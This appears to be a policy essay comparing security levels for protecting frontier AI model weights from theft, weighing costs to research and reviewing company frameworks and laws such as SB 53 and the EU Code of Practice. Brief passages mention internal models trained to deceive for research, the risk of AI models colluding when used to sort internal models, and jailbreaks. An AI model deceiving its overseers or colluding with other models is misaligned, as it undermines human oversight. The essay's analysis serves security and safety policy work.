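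Safety research may still be possible under these restrictions. RAND's plan includes the option of an isolated room where engineers can run any code on the weights, as long as no electronic device enters or leaves. This is expensive and hard to scale up, but a company might manage it for a small safety team. Researchers could also do some of their work on smaller or older models outside the enclaves, though their findings may not apply to the newest model. Thiergart and colleagues list whether signed code can work for this kind of research as an open question.

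A better reply is that theft can also take time away from safety research. If a company has a year's lead that it plans to use for safety work, and security slows that work by 20 percent, it loses the equivalent of 2.4 months. If a thief takes the model halfway through the year and the company abandons the work to keep up, it loses six months. Even if SL5 prevented theft completely, it would therefore save time on average only if the chance of such a theft were otherwise above 40 percent. If security slowed the work by only 5 percent, the threshold would be 10 percent. These figures leave out any harm the thief might do with the model, which would strengthen the case for security.

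Security that slows research is a problem for hawks too. If all of a company's research slowed by 20 percent, the company would lose 2.4 months of progress a year. If every American company slowed down that much and Chinese companies did not, a seven-month American lead would be gone in about three years without any theft. Chinese companies partly follow American ones, so they might slow down as well, but hawks should still want security that researchers can work with.

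Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be, because few people have tried frontier research under rules like these. The pilot sites in Nevo's plan would be a fairly easy place to find out, especially if safety researchers were among the first to use them.

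## Which security level should come first, for which models, and what have companies and lawmakers chosen?

Companies must decide what security to build next, and governments must decide whom to help, without knowing how much SL5 would slow research. One programme would bring every developer of a dangerous model up to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. A competing programme would bring the few leading American developers up to SL5, the level meant to stop most top-priority state operations.

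### SL3 for many developers or SL5 for a few?

The best argument for SL3 everywhere is that companies can start on it today. RAND's experts mostly agreed about what it involves, and none of it has to wait for new chips. It would also protect the less secure companies, which a sensible thief would try first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the leading company has a dangerous capability in January, several others may well have it by the summer, with weaker defences.

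The case for taking a few companies to SL5 is strongest if their next models can do AI research. Very few companies would have such a model, and a state that wanted it could mount operations that SL3 isn't designed to stop. Some of the defences SL5 needs also take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of the danger would probably have them in place too late.

To compare the two programmes, suppose that eight American companies have dangerous models, with two leaders at SL3 and six followers at SL2. In a given year, criminals have a 15 percent chance of stealing the weights from a company at SL2, 2 percent at SL3 and none at SL5. Chinese intelligence has a 70 percent chance at SL2, 50 percent at SL3 and 10 percent at SL5. These numbers are invented, and the calculations treat thefts as independent.

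| Chance in a year | No change | SL3 for the six followers | SL5 for the two leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal at least one dangerous model | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| China steals a leader's model | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| China steals at least one of the eight models | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Raising the followers to SL3 does nothing to stop China from stealing a leader's model, and raising the leaders to SL5 barely reduces the danger from criminals. Under either programme, China could still get a dangerous model from some company. SL5 for the leaders therefore protects only their lead over the followers. That lead matters most if the leaders' models can speed up AI research and the followers' models cannot.

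Followers also have limited time to reach SL3. Free models catch up in roughly half a year, so a follower that took a year to reach SL3 would be too late to protect the model it started with, though it could still protect later ones.

Governments can choose between these programmes, and investors and industry bodies can to some extent, but a single company cannot because it controls only its own defences.

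### In what order should a company build?

RAND generally advises companies to have mature versions of one level's controls before spending heavily on the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. But it advises a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years to identify which higher-level measures take too long to leave until later, and to start on those while it finishes the lower levels.

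There are two good reasons to finish the lower levels first. The first is that higher measures often depend on them. An expensive limit on outgoing data, for example, achieves little until the company has tracked down every copy of the weights, which is an SL2 task. The second is that nobody is sure which measures matter most. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which are most important. A company that picked three measures from SL4 and skipped the rest of SL3 might easily pick the wrong three.

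Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a good example of starting early. The company had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights, although it was not yet trying to stop states that targeted it. It called the limits preliminary and experimental. Because of them, it had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made intruders easier to detect. Anthropic saw the limits as a step towards keeping its weights on isolated networks, which it thought it might eventually have to do.

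RAND's advice resolves much of the dispute, because SL3 comes first under either goal. The remaining disagreement is mostly over how to spend public money, such as whether to help a follower hire a security team or pay a chipmaker to design a safer chip. These options compete less for people than for money, since chip design and ordinary network security require different skills.

### Should danger or a lead decide which models come first?

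The two goals also give different reasons for prioritising a model. Suppose a model is six months behind the frontier but could help a trained biologist make a weapon. It matters to a safety advocate until the public can download an equally capable model, but it hardly matters to a hawk if China already has one. If another model is no more capable than its rivals but costs a tenth as much to run, a hawk would want to keep it from Chinese companies, which compete largely on price, while a safety advocate could reasonably leave it at a lower security level. Both would give first priority to a model that could automate AI research.

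*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, proposes first securing the models that companies use only internally. These include models without safeguards, models that researchers have trained to deceive in order to study deception, and models given extra training in subjects such as biology to show how dangerous a misuser could make them. The essay recommends that any internal model riskier than the company's best public one have defences that can stop OC4 attackers (standard state operations).

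This is a sensible place to begin, because these models have few users and no customers, so strict limits on outgoing data would do little commercial harm. But the absence of safeguards is a weaker reason than it appears, because someone who steals a public model can often remove its safety training cheaply and end up with much the same thing. Extra training in biology is a better reason, since it may give the thief knowledge that the public model lacks. Among internal models, hawks would care most about the next flagship and hardly at all about a small model that researchers had trained to lie.

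Companies may not know which of their internal models are risky. They test models before selling them, but a variant that one team made for an experiment might never get a full evaluation. The essay therefore recommends that companies list every internal model and use an automated process to decide which need testing. It adds that if companies use AI to do this sorting, they should guard against models colluding with each other.

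### Which attackers did Anthropic promise to stop?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic drew up its own list of attackers. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it adopted the standard as a precaution.

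The list included hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who used broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers meaningfully more able to do harm. This is purely a safety argument. A hawk would want to stop Chinese intelligence because the model might help Chinese AI, whether or not China needed help with weapons.

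Anthropic's promise about employees covered only "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from people who had no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights. The standard excluded people who had that access or could request it, although they were best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop both groups.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion the same month. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its restrictions, was more likely to cause this than theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they didn't significantly affect the risk.

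The last step is doubtful, because one employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic could stop a jailbreak once it discovered it, but it could not recall published weights. It could have argued more convincingly that its employees were very unlikely to do this, or that its other controls would stop them. Some of those controls went further than the promise. Anyone who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary.

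### What replaced the promise?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy made if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards, including safeguards against the theft of the model's weights. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to the argument for raising every developer to SL3, but Anthropic concludes that it should promise less on its own.

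In the July 2026 version, the attackers Anthropic recommends guarding against depend on what the model can do. For models that could help a novice make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends the same level and says that even users backed by "top-tier states" should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights.

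SL4 seems too low for that, because a state would have strong reason to make such a model a top-priority target. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because nobody has yet built SL5 security. Anthropic does say that the requirement should rise or fall with the strongest plausible attacker.

The recommendations about insiders are much stricter than in 2025. Companies should restrict even employees with the highest access, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that none can use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also wants models protected against secret changes, not just theft. Protection against tampering serves both the safety and national-competition goals, while restraints on a chief executive mainly serve the safety goal.

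Anthropic says that AI developers would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. This exception for other developers is the clearest sign that Anthropic has the safety goal in mind. Taken literally, it would cover a Chinese developer under such a regime. Someone focused on national competition could not accept that, because a Chinese laboratory with a stolen American model would erase the American lead however careful it was.

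Anthropic promises less specific measures for itself than it recommends to the industry. For models that could make new weapons, it recommends SL4 to the industry but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For models that automate AI research, it plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to log all important development work so that AI can search the records for threats. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had launched the projects by April 2026. It publishes such goals in a roadmap, which it hopes will push its departments to cooperate, but it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

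Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if a company only has to make a strong argument for safety, it will judge that argument itself and find it strong enough whenever the stakes are high. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concludes that hardly any meaningful commitments about releases remain. This is a serious problem for security in particular, because the company has to keep the main evidence for its argument secret. That makes the argument much harder for an outsider to check than whether the company has a two-person rule.

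One firmer commitment depends on Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic would thus use its lead to gain time for safety, whereas hawks want security in order to keep a lead.

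In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model, although it was not obviously far ahead. It moved the start of training from November to January, which gave it about six more weeks to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which is close to what RAND asks for at SL5.

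Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay is 12 to 23 percent of that lead. If theft of the model would erase the whole lead, even someone who cared only about the lead should accept the delay when it lowers the chance of theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points. The United States probably lost less of its lead than this, because other American companies did not have to stop.

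### What have OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised?

OpenAI bases its rule on how dangerous the model is. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, requires extra safety and security controls during development for models that have reached its Critical grade, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, whether or not the company releases them. GPT-6 Astra has that grade for hacking. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the rule an exception among company policies because it clearly covers internal models, but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. It also points out that the rule would not apply to an internal model just below Critical, even if that model was more dangerous than anything OpenAI had released.

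Google DeepMind came closest to using RAND's scale directly. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. It set the level for biological weapons low because the people who would gain most from the model's help had limited resources and so were unlikely to be able to steal it.

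Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025. Both companies assumed that whoever steals a model will also be the one to misuse it. On that assumption, modest security looks like enough if it stops the weak groups that need the model, because the strong states that could still steal it don't need it. The argument fails if the thief sells or publishes the weights. SL2 also doesn't cover insiders, so a company that stopped there would be relying heavily on the loyalty of its staff.

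Both frameworks also call for more protection for a model that automates AI research than for one that helps with weapons. This would suit hawks, although both companies justify it mainly by the risk that AI will advance too fast for anyone to control.

### What does the law require?

| Measure | Attackers it names | Goal it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the developer expects | Safety |
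| California's SB 53 (2025) | "Internal or external parties" | Safety |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | No particular grade of attacker | Safety |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | The most capable states, for military and intelligence data centres; hackers and insiders, for companies | Mainly competition |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Insiders, thieves, saboteurs and foreign states | Both |
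| White House accord (September 2026) | None in the reported terms | Unclear |

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risks, and companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Each signatory writes a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders and non-state outsiders, so the minimum is similar to the list of attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. It must include states only if the developer expects them to attack, but a leading company could hardly claim not to expect this.

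The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This is almost exactly the safety advocate's test, since it depends on what the public can get, not on who is ahead. The European rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer covered models in the EU, while no American measure on the list applies to them to any great extent.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. But the law lets each company decide how strong those defences should be. Companies must report the theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If Chinese intelligence copied a model and nobody was killed or injured as a result, the company would not have to report the theft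 under this provision.

Lohn criticises SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their requirements are generic on incident reports and abstract on cyber defences. He likes California's threshold, which is based on the computing power a developer uses and revenue of at least $500 million, because companies of that size can afford to comply. The threshold suits a competition policy aimed at the leaders better than it suits the safety goal, because a small company with a dangerous model would escape the main duties.

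Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its main policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's record on regulation, complains that this document contains nothing binding about the internal use of models.

The federal measures are more openly about competition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", calls for technical standards for secure data centres where the armed forces and intelligence agencies can run AI. These centres are meant to resist attacks by the most determined and capable states. For private developers, the plan proposes only that federal agencies work with them against hackers, insiders and other threats. The government would thus aim for something like SL5 for its own use, while companies would choose their own level.

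The defence authorisation act for 2026 goes a little further. It directs the Defense Department to draw up security requirements for companies that sell it AI, covering insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft. Its intelligence provisions also order guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The security requirements would not apply to a company that sold nothing to the department, even if its models were dangerous.

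The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could all improve security, but the reported terms don't set a security level or distinguish between criminal gangs and state attackers such as China's Ministry of State Security.

### What might lawmakers do next?

Lohn wants a federal standard with more detail than the state laws. If Congress won't pass one, he suggests federal cybersecurity directives like those that pipeline and railway operators have had to follow under both Biden and Trump. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might be able to issue similar orders to AI companies, or at least make them report breaches. But layoffs have left it short of staff, so it might struggle to check whether companies comply.

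He also thinks Congress should demand security assurances before giving AI companies public help, such as energy, loan guarantees or relief from building rules. This would give the government some influence over companies that don't sell to the Pentagon. It would work best on the companies building the largest data centres, so it would probably do more to advance SL5 at a few leading companies than SL3 at their smaller competitors.

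Distillation campaigns need separate rules. Lohn says existing laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage may not forbid them. A Senate bill introduced in April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, might help make them explicitly illegal, though he doubts it is strong enough to deter model theft.

Amodei has proposed a law that would do more for the safety goal. It would require companies to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either if the risk was unacceptable. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Such a law could cover the internal models that the state laws handle poorly. But Mowshowitz warns that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law, so a weak federal standard could leave the public with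 less protection than before.

### How much does actual security vary?

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. They note that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. Companies use these frameworks to describe what they intend to do, but their descriptions are hard to compare. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels, OpenAI has its own grades of danger, and Anthropic now asks for strong arguments, so a reader could not tell from the three frameworks which company's weights were hardest to steal.

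*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier companies are broadly at SL3, with some measures from SL4. For example, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its staff's devices. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, whereas SL4 requires limits in hardware. The estimate is one outsider's judgement about several companies, and it may be generous. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began to offer Mythos Preview to a small group of customers, unauthorised people reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model. They seem to have been able to use the model rather than copy it, but SL3 is supposed to include suppliers whose security matches the company's own.

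By the end of November Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. We can't conclude much from the number without knowing how many of the flaws an attacker could have used to reach the weights. But it does suggest that a company can adopt more than 100 new security controls, as Anthropic had by May 2025, and still have many flaws in its systems.

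If the goal is SL3 everywhere, the companies that have published nothing may matter most, and there is even less evidence about them. Lawmakers would learn more from a common test than from another set of frameworks. RAND's SL4 already includes attempts by companies to steal their own weights, by hand and with automated tools. An outside team could try the same at every developer, using a decoy file as large as the model weights, and report how far it got.
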